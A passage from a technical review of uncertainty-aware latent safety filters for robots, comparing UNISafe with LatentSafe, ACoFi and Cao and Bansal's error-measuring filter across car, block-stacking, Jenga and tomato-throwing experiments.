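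Some tasks require safety only until the robot reaches its target. Hsu and colleagues mention a vehicle that must not enter an intersection until it has reached a place where other traffic can see it. For most robots, however, the designer will want safety to continue after arrival. One way to do this is to solve UNISafe's avoid-only problem first, then replace g(z) with the smaller of g(z) and the resulting safety value. Reaching the target then counts only if the robot can keep avoiding both known and uncertainty failures forever.

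A stronger requirement is that the robot can remain in the target. The designer can find the part of the target where this is possible by treating everything outside the target as a failure, then use that part as the new target. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) notes that if the robot can stay in the target set forever, it can also stay in the whole reach-avoid set forever. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) adds that the robot must not leave the target after first entering it, so it cannot pass through and come back. In the delivery example, either requirement removes even the bay when ε is below 0.1, because standing still there is an uncertainty failure.

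A filter that uses the reach-avoid value still does not guarantee arrival. If the task policy drives back and forth between the depot and corner 1, every action leaves the bay reachable, so the filter accepts them all. A deadline would prevent this. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) defines its reach-avoid set by whether a policy arrives within a given number of steps. A filter could count down from that number with each action and intervene when the remaining steps are just enough to reach the bay.

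### Targets in latent-space research

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to use a latent-space reach-avoid value function that treats high uncertainty as a failure. Recent latent safety filters, including those of Cao and Bansal, *CrossSafe* (2026) and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), still use the avoid-only equation. Reach-avoid values are used in robot planning. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) scores the steps of a plan by the probability of reaching the goal before a failure, but does not treat missing data as a failure. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) trains a latent space to show which states can be reached within a limited number of actions, and leaves uncertainty-aware reachability to future work.

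*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) describes the most similar method, a planner that searches a latent world model for a path to a goal image. The planner surrounds the path with a tube, sized by conformal calibration, to allow for prediction errors. The whole tube must avoid known failures and stay inside an ellipsoid that contains most of the calibration data. The ellipsoid serves a similar purpose to the uncertainty threshold, but it limits latent states rather than transitions, so it would miss a hallucinated jump between two states inside it.

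Nath and colleagues tested the planner in about 35 trials on each of three simulated tasks. It reached the goal safely in 100% of trials with a two-jointed arm, 94% with a cube that the gripper had to keep low, and 89% with a rope that two arms moved around an obstacle. The familiarity limit probably contributed little. Without the tubes, adding the limit raised safe arrivals from 22% to 28% on the cube task but lowered them from 69% to 61% on the rope task, differences of two or three trials. A LatentSafe-type filter reached every rope goal but avoided the obstacle in only 37% of trials. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) also uses calibrated error tubes, together with a backup policy, to screen a planner's proposals.

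### Making uncertainty the target

A robot can also seek out uncertainty instead of avoiding it, like the exploring agent of Shyam and colleagues. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* with a reach-avoid problem, in which the robot must reach a target while avoiding a set of states on the way.

The monitor for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, is meant to detect when a fixed balancing policy will soon be unable to prevent a fall. Training it requires examples of near-falls, which ordinary walking rarely produces. Placing the simulated robot directly in unusual poses doesn't work well, because small errors in the joint positions make solid parts overlap and corrupt the simulation. The robot therefore has to move into these states from ones it has already visited.

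Feng and colleagues repeat four steps:

1. They run the balancing policy and train a network to predict a failure score W, which is low if the policy will bring the robot back to a steady upright stance. A second network learns to copy the first on the same data, and the difference between their outputs gives the uncertainty σ.
2. They train an explorer to reach states of high uncertainty while avoiding states that the monitor confidently considers unrecoverable.
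3. They run the explorer from stored states and save up to five of the uncertain states it finds in each run.
4. They start the balancing policy from the saved states and add the outcomes to the training data.

The loop ends when the explorer finds too few new states or a set number of rounds is over. With σ₀ and W₀ as the thresholds, and the signs used here, the explorer's margins are

g = σ − σ₀ and ℓ = max{ W₀ − W, σ − σ₀ }

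The target margin is UNISafe's uncertainty margin with its sign reversed. The failure margin is negative only if W is above W₀ and σ is below σ₀, so an unfamiliar state never counts as a failure, however bad the prediction for it.

On a Dubins car with random disturbances, the final monitor confidently recognised 66% of the truly recoverable states. With random exploration it recognised 27%, or 41% if each run kept a constant bias in one direction. Many of the remaining states could be reached only through unrecoverable ones. The explorer's controls limit what it can learn, since letting it also push the car sideways raised the figure to 92%.

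For the humanoid, the explorer adjusted six hip-joint angles and pushed the torso with up to 50 newtons. After 30 rounds, or about six hours, Feng and colleagues tested the monitor on states that followed a one-second push of 100 newtons. It correctly classified 89% of recoverable states, up from 67%, and 87% of those in the hardest group, up from 43%. About 94% of the states it classified as recoverable were in fact recoverable.

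In use, the monitor still switches to the balancing policy if either W or the uncertainty σ is too high. In simulated walks with pushes of up to 0.3 seconds, it reduced falls from 12.2% to 8.9%. With a walking policy that received noisy and interrupted sensor readings, falls dropped from 47.8% to 20.8%, but the monitor intervened in 95% of trials. These trials did not compare monitors trained with and without exploration, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the new data. The tests on the physical robot were only qualitative.

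Feng and colleagues criticise UNISafe for relying on the coverage of a dataset collected beforehand, and Seo and colleagues suggest using epistemic uncertainty as a reward for collecting more data. In the delivery example, recordings of harmless trips through the gate might lower its uncertainty from 0.9 to 0.2, which would open the short route at ε = 0.3. If the recordings instead showed the robot getting stuck, the route would stay closed, but the uncertainty failure would become a known failure that the classifier could recognise elsewhere.

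For this to work in UNISafe, the designer would have to retrain the world model as well as the ensemble. If only the ensemble were retrained on the new trips, its predictors could agree about the gate while the world model still hallucinated there, and the filter would rely on the hallucinated predictions. The designer would also have to recalibrate the threshold, because the new ensemble would give different scores and the old calibration recordings would no longer represent all the familiar data.

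The explorer avoids only failures that the monitor already predicts with confidence, so on a real Jenga robot it could topple the tower while testing whether an unfamiliar push is safe. In a simulator, such a fall does no damage.

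## Does the enlarged failure set prevent failures?

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on the Dubins car, on a simulated robot arm that pulls a block out of a stack, and on a real arm that plays Jenga. UNISafe recognised more unsafe states than LatentSafe in the car experiments and had fewer accidents in both arm tasks. Failures still occurred in all three settings, and UNISafe left more runs unfinished in the simulated block task.

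### A hazard that appears in no recording

Seo and colleagues used the car experiment with the centre line, in which the training data contain no failures, to compare UNISafe's uncertainty score with five alternatives:

- the variance of the predicted means, from an ensemble whose members predict only a mean;
- the same variance from several dynamics models inside one world model;
- the largest variance that any predictor gives, which mainly reflects noise;
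- an estimate of how common the pair of latent state and action is in the training data;
- the same estimate for the latent state alone.

They calibrated every threshold on the same held-out recordings and trained a value function for each score. The last column below gives the share of runs from random starts in which the resulting fallback policy kept the car safe.

| Uncertainty score | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states accepted | Safe runs |
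|---|---|---|---|
| UNISafe's divergence | 93.1% | 4.9% | 96.7% |
| Variance of means | 88.8% | 2.8% | 93.8% |
| Several dynamics models | 84.6% | 2.4% | 92.5% |
| Largest predicted variance | 78.5% | 11.9% | 79.0% |
| Density of state and action | 98.1% | 12.3% | 76.9% |
| Density of state alone | 99.3% | 43.8% | 64.0% |

UNISafe's score did best overall, but only slightly better than the plain variance of means. Their accuracies, averaged over safe and unsafe states, were 0.94 and 0.93. Seo and colleagues point out that the car's motion contains little randomness, so separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty matters less here. They report one figure per score and no spread over repeated training runs, so the 0.01 difference is weak evidence that UNISafe's score is better.

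The paper also states that methods which do not target epistemic uncertainty accept more unsafe states. This is true of the score that uses the largest predicted variance, but the two scores that use the variance of means accepted fewer unsafe states than UNISafe's score did and rejected more of the safe ones.

Average accuracy can also hide how often a score accepts unsafe states, which is the more dangerous error. The density of state and action and the variance of means both have an average accuracy of 0.93, but the car stayed safe in only 77% of runs with the density score, compared with 94% with the variance. The density score rejected hardly any safe states but accepted more than four times as many unsafe states as the variance did. Wrongly rejecting a safe state often does no harm, but the fallback policy tends to end up in wrongly accepted states because it picks the highest value.

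The paper's text is inconsistent with its table on the score that uses only the density of the latent state. According to the text, this score often marks familiar safe states as unfamiliar. The table shows the opposite error: the score accepts nearly all safe states but also 44% of unsafe ones. The table is more plausible, because a score based only on the latent state cannot detect a hallucinated jump.

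The same row of the table also probably has two numbers swapped. It lists a precision (the share of accepted states that are safe) of 0.799 and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the share of safe states accepted) of 0.667. With 99.3% of safe states accepted, a precision of 0.667 would give an F1 score of about 0.80. Neither mistake affects the ranking of the scores.

### A few failures among many careful drives

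In the second car experiment, the hazard is the round obstacle. The training data consist of 1,000 expert trajectories, which never enter the unsafe set, and 50 random ones, which may hit the obstacle. LatentSafe classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe.

Seo and colleagues then picked 181 hard starting states, in which the car points towards the obstacle but can still avoid it. LatentSafe's fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 63% of them (about 114), and UNISafe's from 82% (about 148).

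The choice of data favoured UNISafe. The expert driver knew the exact safety value, steered at random until it reached the edge of the unsafe set, and took only safe actions there. The recordings therefore become sparse where the car can no longer avoid failure, so in this experiment "unfamiliar" meant almost the same as "unsafe". Someone who collects data for a real robot does not know where that edge is and will probably stay well away from it. Many harmless states would then be unfamiliar too, and UNISafe would forbid them, which is the excess caution that Huriot and colleagues criticise.

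The advantage also disappears over the full set of about 10,000 safe starts, which includes the hard ones. LatentSafe's fallback policy succeeded from 98% of these starts and UNISafe's from 97%. UNISafe's policy did better from the hard starts, where the car was heading for the obstacle, but worse from the rest. LatentSafe's policy failed from about 67 hard starts and roughly 130 others, while UNISafe's failed from about 33 hard starts and roughly 270 others. These counts are approximate because the percentages are rounded, but rounding cannot reverse the order. Seo and colleagues do not discuss this difference. One possible cause is that UNISafe's policy sometimes avoids safe actions because they are unfamiliar.

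The fallback policy is in control from the first step of these runs, so they test it without the rest of the filter. LatentSafe's value function fails to flag 30% of unsafe states, so in normal use its fallback policy might often take over too late. Testing the complete filters could therefore have shown a larger gap.

### How much data makes the penalty unnecessary?

Seo and colleagues repeated the experiment with the round obstacle, keeping the 1,000 expert trajectories and varying the number of random ones. The table gives the accuracy of each value function, averaged over safe and unsafe states:

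| Random trajectories | Share of data labelled as failure | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without random trajectories, LatentSafe has an accuracy of 0.50, which a filter can reach by classifying every state as safe. UNISafe reaches 0.84 with no recorded failures and 0.93 with ten random trajectories. LatentSafe needs between 100 and 500 random trajectories to match that 0.93. With 500 or more, the two are equally accurate.

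The uncertainty penalty therefore replaces data about failures, and it is most useful when such data are hard to collect. A designer could easily collect 500 random drives with a simulated car and use LatentSafe, but on a real robot many of those drives would end in accidents.

LatentSafe's accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.75 when the number of random trajectories rose from 50 to 100. More data should not make a filter worse, so this drop probably comes from chance differences between training runs. If chance can shift the result by nearly 0.1, the small differences between uncertainty scores in the first car experiment could easily change with retraining. The gap between LatentSafe and UNISafe is more convincing because it appears in all four settings with scarce data.

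### Pulling a block from a stack

In the simulated block task, an arm must pull out the middle block of a stack of three so that the top block ends up on the bottom one. This task differs from the one with green and red blocks in the LatentSafe experiments. The filter receives seven numbers describing the position of the arm and gripper, along with images from two cameras.

The task policy comes from DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a policy inside a world model. The reward included a penalty for dropping blocks, but the policy still failed in 41% of runs. Seo and colleagues recorded 3,000 of its trajectories, including failures, to train the filters. They then tested each filter from 1,000 random starts, counting any run that ended without success or failure as a timeout.

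| Filter | Successes | Failures | Timeouts | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| SafeOnly | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe with variance of means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |
| UNISafe with largest predicted variance | 64% | 25% | 11% | 38.7% |
| UNISafe with density estimate | 66% | 24% | 10% | 27.9% |

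UNISafe had a third fewer failures than LatentSafe, a drop of about ten percentage points. With 1,000 runs per filter, the choice of starting states could explain a difference of two or three points, but not ten. Successes rose by only four points while timeouts rose by seven, so the rise in timeouts accounts for more than half of the drop in failures.

The result also qualifies the data-quantity test, because the uncertainty penalty helped even though failures were common in these recordings. An arm that can move and turn in every direction has far more ways to drop a block than a car with three actions has to hit an obstacle. The recordings also show only what the task policy did, while the fallback policy searches among movements the task policy may never have tried.

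UNISafe still failed in one run out of five. This may be partly because it averages over possible outcomes, a weakness that Seo and Bajcsy later tried to correct.

SafeOnly's failure set includes uncertainty failures but no known failures. Seo and colleagues trained its world model on 1,500 successful trajectories, so the filter could detect accidents only as unfamiliar states. SafeOnly succeeded almost as often as UNISafe and overrode far fewer actions, but its failure rate was eight percentage points higher and close to LatentSafe's. Seo and colleagues conclude that recordings of successes are not enough for a complex task. However, SafeOnly also had half as many recordings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of leaving out failures.

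#### The cruder score with fewer failures

Seo and colleagues write that UNISafe achieves the lowest failure rate. A filter that counts both kinds of failure did have the lowest rate, but it wasn't the version they recommend, which uses the divergence. That version failed in 20% of runs, compared with 18% for the variance of means, a difference that could be due to chance. The variance of means also timed out in 28% of runs, compared with 8% for the divergence, which is too large a difference to be due to chance. Among the runs that finished, 25% failed with the variance of means and 22% with the divergence.

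Which version is better depends on how bad a failure is compared with a timeout. If a failure is c times as bad, the total harm over 100 runs, measured in timeouts, is 18c + 28 with the variance of means and 20c + 8 with the divergence, so the divergence is better only when c is below 10. It is clearly the better choice when a failure means a toppled stack of blocks, but for a robot working beside a person, one failure might well be worse than ten timeouts. By the same calculation, UNISafe is better than LatentSafe if a failure is more than about 0.7 times as bad as a timeout.

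All the alternative scores lowered the failure rate compared with LatentSafe, but they also lowered the success rate. Only the divergence reduced failures while raising the success rate. This result supports the argument for removing aleatoric uncertainty from the score more strongly than the car experiment did.

Seo and colleagues call the recommended version's behaviour "non-conservative". That is fair compared with the variance of means, but the filter still overrode more than a third of all actions, five times as many as LatentSafe did.

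The world model's average training loss indicates how well it predicted what happened in each run. The loss was 59 without a filter, 60 with LatentSafe and 43 with UNISafe, which suggests that UNISafe kept the arm in more familiar situations. However, a low loss can also occur because the robot has stalled, which makes it easy to predict. Runs with the variance of means had the lowest loss, 39, and the most timeouts.

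### Varied blocks and a second task policy

A filter should work with any task policy, so Seo and colleagues added a second one. Diffusion Policy learns by imitating demonstrations, in this case 200 safe ones. They also made the task harder by varying the size, weight and friction of the blocks. Each cell below gives the percentage of failures, then of timeouts:

| Blocks | Task policy | No filter | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
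|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | DreamerV3 | 41 / 1 | 30 / 1 | 20 / 8 |
| Standard | Diffusion Policy | 44 / 4 | 51 / 7 | 15 / 28 |
| Varied | DreamerV3 | 52 / 0 | 49 / 0 | 22 / 14 |
| Varied | Diffusion Policy | 58 / 25 | 62 / 20 | 31 / 31 |

UNISafe had the fewest failures and the most successes in all four settings. Its advantage over LatentSafe was larger in the three new settings than in the original one. SafeOnly did nearly as well as UNISafe in the original setting but failed in 38% to 53% of runs in the three new ones.

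With Diffusion Policy, LatentSafe did worse than no filter. A sequence of images from the test with varied blocks suggests how this can happen. The task policy pulled the block in one direction, LatentSafe detected the danger too late, and its fallback policy then moved abruptly and caused the failure. UNISafe intervened earlier and kept the block stable.

UNISafe's main drawback is also clearest with Diffusion Policy. On the standard blocks, timeouts rose from 4% without a filter to 28%, although UNISafe overrode the same share of actions as it did with DreamerV3, about 38%. Diffusion Policy is slower even without a filter, averaging 87 steps per run compared with 61 for DreamerV3. UNISafe raised these averages to 150 and 96. Diffusion Policy, which imitates 200 demonstrations, may also struggle to continue from where the fallback policy leaves the arm, because the demonstrations contain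 few such positions. If so, the number of timeouts depends on how well the task policy recovers from interruptions as well as on how often the filter interrupts it.

### Fifty replayed collapses

For the Jenga experiment, Seo and colleagues collected 720 training trajectories on a real arm. The arm removed the block in 480 of them, failed in 90, and moved at random without touching the tower in 150. A person then controlled the arm with each filter running. With UNISafe, the operator could tilt the block and work it loose, and the filter intervened when the movements became erratic. LatentSafe allowed such movements, and the tower fell. These demonstrations show that UNISafe allows delicate work, but they give no success rate.

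In a separate test, Seo and colleagues took 50 recorded action sequences that had each brought the tower down and replayed them with each filter. LatentSafe failed in 41 of the 50 trials (82%) and UNISafe in 4 (8%), a difference far too large to be due to chance. UNISafe overrode 19% of the actions, and LatentSafe 8%.

The filter margin was 0.05 for UNISafe and 0.2 for LatentSafe. A higher margin makes the filter intervene sooner, and Seo and colleagues chose 0.2 because LatentSafe's safety values were inflated, so the difference was meant to help LatentSafe. They do not give results for other margins. A still higher one might have narrowed the gap, though probably with more interventions.

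The experiment had no control without a filter. Block positions vary slightly between trials, so a sequence that toppled one tower might leave another standing. It is therefore unclear whether LatentSafe kept the other nine towers from collapsing or whether they would have stood anyway. This uncertainty hardly matters for UNISafe, since 41 of the 50 sequences still led to failure with LatentSafe.

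Replayed actions also test a filter less severely than a live operator would. Each recorded action moves the arm relative to its current position, so once the filter has replaced a few actions, the rest of the sequence may miss the tower altogether. An operator who still wanted the block would see this and try again, perhaps several times. LatentSafe had the same advantage and mostly failed, so the comparison between the filters is still valid, but 8% may be too low an estimate for a determined operator.

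The replays also cannot show how much UNISafe would disrupt successful attempts, because every replayed sequence had ended in a collapse. A filter that froze the arm would have scored perfectly. Measuring disruption would require replays of successful sequences or, better, complete games with a count of blocks removed and games abandoned. The simulated block task had such a count, and timeouts were the main drawback there.

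Seo and colleagues also do not say whether the 50 sequences were among the 90 failures in the training data. If they were, the test mainly shows that UNISafe prevents known failures better than LatentSafe does. That would still be useful, because hallucinated escapes can hide known failures too, but evidence about unseen failures would then have to come from the car experiments and the live demonstrations.

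All these experiments come from one group at Carnegie Mellon University. Nakamura and Bajcsy also developed LatentSafe, so the group knew how to make the baseline work. In most of the comparisons both filters also learned from the same data, so the uncertainty penalty probably caused the difference. But the same group chose the tasks. Both arm tasks involve pulling a block from a stack with the same make of arm, and in Jenga the tower's arrangement was fixed. Seo and colleagues state that the model cannot reliably filter actions on a tower with an entirely different arrangement, although it can recognise the tower as unfamiliar. Other groups would need to test whether the gains carry over to other tasks. The stalling has already appeared elsewhere, in Cao and Bansal's globe-carrying simulation.

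## What happens when the uncertainty estimate is wrong?

UNISafe treats disagreement among its predictors as a sign of danger. If the predictors agree on a false prediction, the filter can allow a dangerous action. If they disagree about a harmless action, the filter blocks it, and the robot may never finish its task.

### Imagined rollouts drift back to familiar states

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement tracks a world model's error over a long imagined rollout. They used recurrent state-space models, the type used in the Dreamer algorithms, on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. They trained five models per task, each with a separate ensemble of five one-step predictors, much like UNISafe's.

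The true error is hard to measure from latent states, so Berger and colleagues added a decoder that translates them into body positions. They used each model to predict 50 steps, ran the same actions in the simulator, and measured how far the predicted positions were from the simulator's. For each trained model, they used the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and repeated every rollout ten times.

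Disagreement stayed low from the familiar starts, even as the error grew. It was high at first from the unfamiliar starts but soon fell to the same low level, while the error kept growing.

Plots of the rollouts suggest that this may happen because the model's transitions pull imagined states towards regions of latent space that the training data cover well, whether or not the real body would end up there. Berger and colleagues also plotted a model that predicts body positions directly, without a latent space. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, so the error was easy to notice. They describe this part of their work as observation rather than a definitive finding.

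Some of the fall in disagreement would happen in almost any model. Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starts because disagreement peaked there, so it was likely to be lower a few steps later. The familiar starts are better evidence because, by the same reasoning, their disagreement should have risen, and it did not.

Disagreement was still informative about single steps. Starts with high disagreement also had larger initial errors, and these errors shrank when the model received a new observation at every step.

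### What the drift does to the value function

UNISafe checks for uncertainty failures using disagreement along imagined rollouts, where Berger and colleagues found disagreement unreliable. Taking the minimum over time gives some protection, because a transition above the threshold ε at the start of a rollout keeps the value negative even if the model then returns to familiar states.

The minimum doesn't help when a rollout goes wrong gradually. Suppose ε = 0.5, and each step of the world model adds 2 cm of error, placing the imagined car further from an obstacle than the real one. After 20 steps, the two cars are 40 cm apart. If the recordings cover the imagined positions well, every transition may have an uncertainty of only 0.1, so the filter finds no failure. The uncertainty at step 20 depends on how familiar the imagined position is, not on how far it is from the real car.

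Shorter rollouts keep the imagined states closer to the data but do not remove the problem. The safety Bellman equation passes values from each state to the one before it, so a value can depend on a chain of predictions much longer than any single rollout.

Berger and colleagues also found that imagined rollouts overestimated reward. Their training data came from policies learning to earn reward, so the familiar regions were probably also the rewarding ones. A safety filter could have the same bias if most of its recordings are safe, because rollouts would drift towards safe states and the margins would stay positive. If the recordings contain many failures, rollouts could instead drift towards familiar failures and make the filter too cautious. Berger and colleagues did not test a safety filter, so the size of either effect is unknown.

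The run-time check D(z, a) > ε is more reliable because it starts from a latent state that the encoder has just computed from a real observation, and it covers only the next transition. However, it gives only one step of warning. The value function is meant to give earlier warning, but it is affected by the drift.

### Errors that every predictor shares

The problem also occurs outside long rollouts. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position*, divide a model's error into variance, which is how much predictions change from one training run to the next, and bias, which is the error that remains after averaging over many training runs. Comparing an ensemble's members can measure variance but cannot detect a bias they all share.

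They illustrate this with a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. Regularisation, which discourages networks from fitting complicated functions, made the members of an ensemble miss the oscillations in the same way. Because the members agreed, the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low where the predictions were badly wrong. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty was high there, although the data on the left contained almost no noise.

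Because of this confusion of error with noise, prediction errors on recorded transitions can also lower UNISafe's score, which should reveal them. A predictor that minimises the training loss learns a variance equal to the noise variance plus its own squared error. In the earlier example, two predictors with means 2 apart and a noise variance of 1 gave u ≈ 0.38. If one mean is 1 too high and the other 1 too low, each predictor learns a variance of 2, and u falls to 0.22.

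Ensembles also miss part of the variance. Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on 20 samples of data, with 10 sets of starting weights for each, and compared the spread of their predictions with the estimate from an ordinary ten-member ensemble. The ensemble captured only the variation due to starting weights. UNISafe's predictors are the same kind of ensemble, since they all learn from the same recordings. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, for example on held-out data. On that reading, a prediction may be inaccurate even when its score is low, though a high score is still a reason for caution.

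Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, describe predictors that shared an error about an obstacle in simulated driving. They trained a small classifier to detect obstacles from the latent state and tested it on 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without. They measured the probability that a random sequence with an obstacle scores higher than a random one without, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.85 when the latent state came from a real observation, 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after 15. When they scored sequences by the disagreement among five predictors instead, the probability was 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the predictors all lose the obstacle in the same way. Without the mechanisms that used the obstacles' true coordinates, the car avoided none of the three obstacles on a route it drove three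 times.

The study covers a single trained model. Its classifier learned only from latent states based on observations, so it may work less well on imagined ones for other reasons. The test shows only that disagreement did not mark sequences with obstacles. It did not compare disagreement with the size of the prediction error.

### A slippery patch

Cao and Bansal tested UNISafe by training a world model on 1,500 recordings of a Dubins car on a normal floor, then adding a slippery patch where the car moves 1.5 times as fast.

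The change matters because a faster car makes wider turns. With the settings of the earlier Dubins car examples, the radius of the tightest turn would grow from 0.8 m to 1.2 m. A car heading straight for the middle of an obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m would have to start turning 0.70 m before the edge, but the limit under a value function trained at normal speed would still be 0.52 m.

In the run that Cao and Bansal show, the car reached the patch at step 10. UNISafe's uncertainty score hardly changed and stayed below the threshold until the car hit the obstacle. A map of the score over positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the patch and the normal floor.

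UNISafe calculates the uncertainty score from how much its predictors' outputs differ. The predictors receive a latent state and an action, both of which can look ordinary on the patch. When they do, the predictors all predict what would happen on a normal floor, as they learned from the recordings, and the score stays low. A threshold low enough to flag the patch would also flag ordinary driving.

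LatentSafe and ACoFi crashed too. ACoFi, which becomes stricter after its value function overestimates safety, did not react for several steps after the car entered the patch. It compares the value function with a target calculated from the same function, and the two can agree even when both come from a wrong model.

### Measuring the error instead

The filter that Cao and Bansal propose does not try to predict where the world model will be wrong. It measures how wrong the model has just been. At each step it does the following:

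1. It compares the latent state that the world model predicted for this moment with the one that the encoder infers from the new observation. The distance between them is the prediction error e.
2. It stores e and chooses a radius q that a fraction α_t of the stored errors exceed. It adjusts α_t by adaptive conformal inference, as ACoFi does, so the radius tends to grow after an error exceeds it and to shrink otherwise.
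3. It limits the radius to a maximum, q_max, so that the search in the next step stays near states the model knows. Cao and Bansal set q_max from held-out recordings with the same two-step calibration that UNISafe uses for ε.
4. It predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action, and searches all latent states within the radius for the one with the lowest safety value. The search uses gradient descent and moves back to the boundary whenever it leaves the permitted region.
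5. It allows the action if this lowest value exceeds the filter margin δ. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.5, the value falls by 0.3 per unit of distance in the worst direction, and δ = 0.15. With a radius of 0.5 the lowest value is 0.35, so the filter allows the action. If large errors have raised the radius to 1.5, the lowest value is 0.05 and the filter rejects the same action.

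The filter starts with no stored errors, so it uses the maximum radius and is at its most cautious. The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery patch. The radius grew, the lowest value fell, and the fallback policy steered the car away in time.

Because of the extra search, the filter took about 40 milliseconds per step on a real arm, compared with 17 to 18 for the other filters. The arm ran at 15 steps per second, which leaves 67 milliseconds per step.

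### What the guarantee covers

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. Let α be the target rate for adaptive conformal inference, λ its learning rate, and α_traj and α_cal the two error levels used to calibrate q_max. For a new trajectory of T steps, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most

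α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(λT)

With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, as in ACoFi's car experiment, the last term is again 17/T. The simulated arm task used α_traj = 0.1 and α_cal = 0.05, so the limit for a 100-step trajectory is 0.47, with 95% probability. On the real arm both levels were 0.25, so the limit for 100 steps is 0.62, with 75% probability. For trajectories of up to 30 steps, the real arm's limit is above 1 and therefore guarantees nothing.

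The limit also applies to prediction errors rather than accidents, so a single step outside the radius could cause a crash. Even if the next state always lies within the radius, its safety value still comes from the old world model. On the slippery patch, the filter allows for one surprising step, but the value function is still based on normal speed for every later step. Cao and Bansal state that the method offers no formal safety guarantee. The proof also assumes exchangeability, which the filter's own interventions can undermine.

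The filter is reactive, as Cao and Bansal acknowledge, and it can take several steps to respond. Suppose it has stored 100 small errors, α_t is 0.2, and every error on the patch is large. The radius stays small after the first three large errors, because they are too few among so many small ones, and grows only after the fourth, when α_t has fallen to 0.04. At 1.5 m/s and 0.05 seconds per step, the car has by then covered 0.3 m, more than the extra 0.18 m it needs for its wider turn. In the published run, the car reached the patch at step 10, when the filter had stored so few errors that one or two large ones would have been enough to enlarge the radius, so a longer drive before the patch would have been a harder test.

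Another weakness is using plain distance in latent space, since two latent states equally far from a prediction may not be equally plausible outcomes. Seo and Bajcsy examined this with a Dubins car whose steering sometimes reversed at random. A filter trained against the worst state within a calibrated distance classified 79% of safe states as unsafe, compared with 4% when they measured closeness with the world model's predicted distribution. Their filter used the worst case at every imagined step, so its excess caution could accumulate. Cao and Bansal apply the worst case only to the next state, so the effect is probably smaller in their filter.

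The method also needs observations that reveal the error. In the earlier example of an encoder that discards a cart's position, the predicted and observed latent states can match perfectly while the cart rolls off its track. Mootz and colleagues note that this limit applies to every filter that works on the latent state, including monitors of model error.

### Disagreement where the robot could act safely

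In a second simulation, Cao and Bansal had a robot arm pick up a globe and place it on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 scripted trajectories, 1,286 of which ended in failure. They trained the task policy to imitate 600 simulated trajectories.

The filters were compared first under ordinary conditions and then with two kinds of artificial mismatch. One changed the time covered by a single step of the world model from 0.1 seconds to 0.2 or 0.05 seconds. The other delayed the observations by two or four steps.

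Under ordinary conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to those of the other filters. With the mismatches, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished, while Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi.

The runs went unfinished because UNISafe's fallback policy often moved the arm into positions where the predictors disagreed again, causing the repeated alarms described earlier. Cao and Bansal's filter does not count unfamiliarity as a failure. Its fallback policy could pull the arm back from the vase until the safety value rose, and then return control to the task policy.

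UNISafe's high uncertainty may have been justified in these runs, since the mismatches made the world model less accurate. Its conservative filtering also prevented failures. But the filter treats every high-uncertainty transition as unsafe, including those that would have let the arm back away and continue.

Cao and Bansal's filter also left more runs unfinished under the mismatches. They attribute this partly to the task policy, which had never learned to resume after an interruption. They also argue that an unfinished run is less serious than a failure because the robot can still try again. The same argument supports UNISafe, but it is weaker for a robot that stalls every time, since another attempt would probably end the same way.

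### Forceful throws and delayed images

Cao and Bansal then compared the four filters on a real arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They trained the world model on 350 successful and 150 failed trajectories, and replayed recorded actions with each filter running. They tested each filter on 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. They used the failed recordings to test whether a filter could prevent the failure, and the successful ones to test whether it would interfere with a good throw.

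When the replays resembled the training data, every filter prevented many failures. In the second condition, the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan. Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe prevented many of these failures, while LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few. UNISafe could detect the danger because its predictors take the action as an input, and the action was unfamiliar.

In the third condition, the filters received images that were ten steps old, a delay of two thirds of a second. Cao and Bansal's filter still prevented many failures, twice as many as the best of the other three. In the run that Cao and Bansal show in detail, UNISafe's uncertainty stayed below the threshold because an old image of a dustpan is still familiar, so the predictors still agreed. But the prediction error stayed high throughout the run, and rose sharply when the dustpan tilted and the actions no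 longer matched the old images.

### UNISafe as a competitor's baseline

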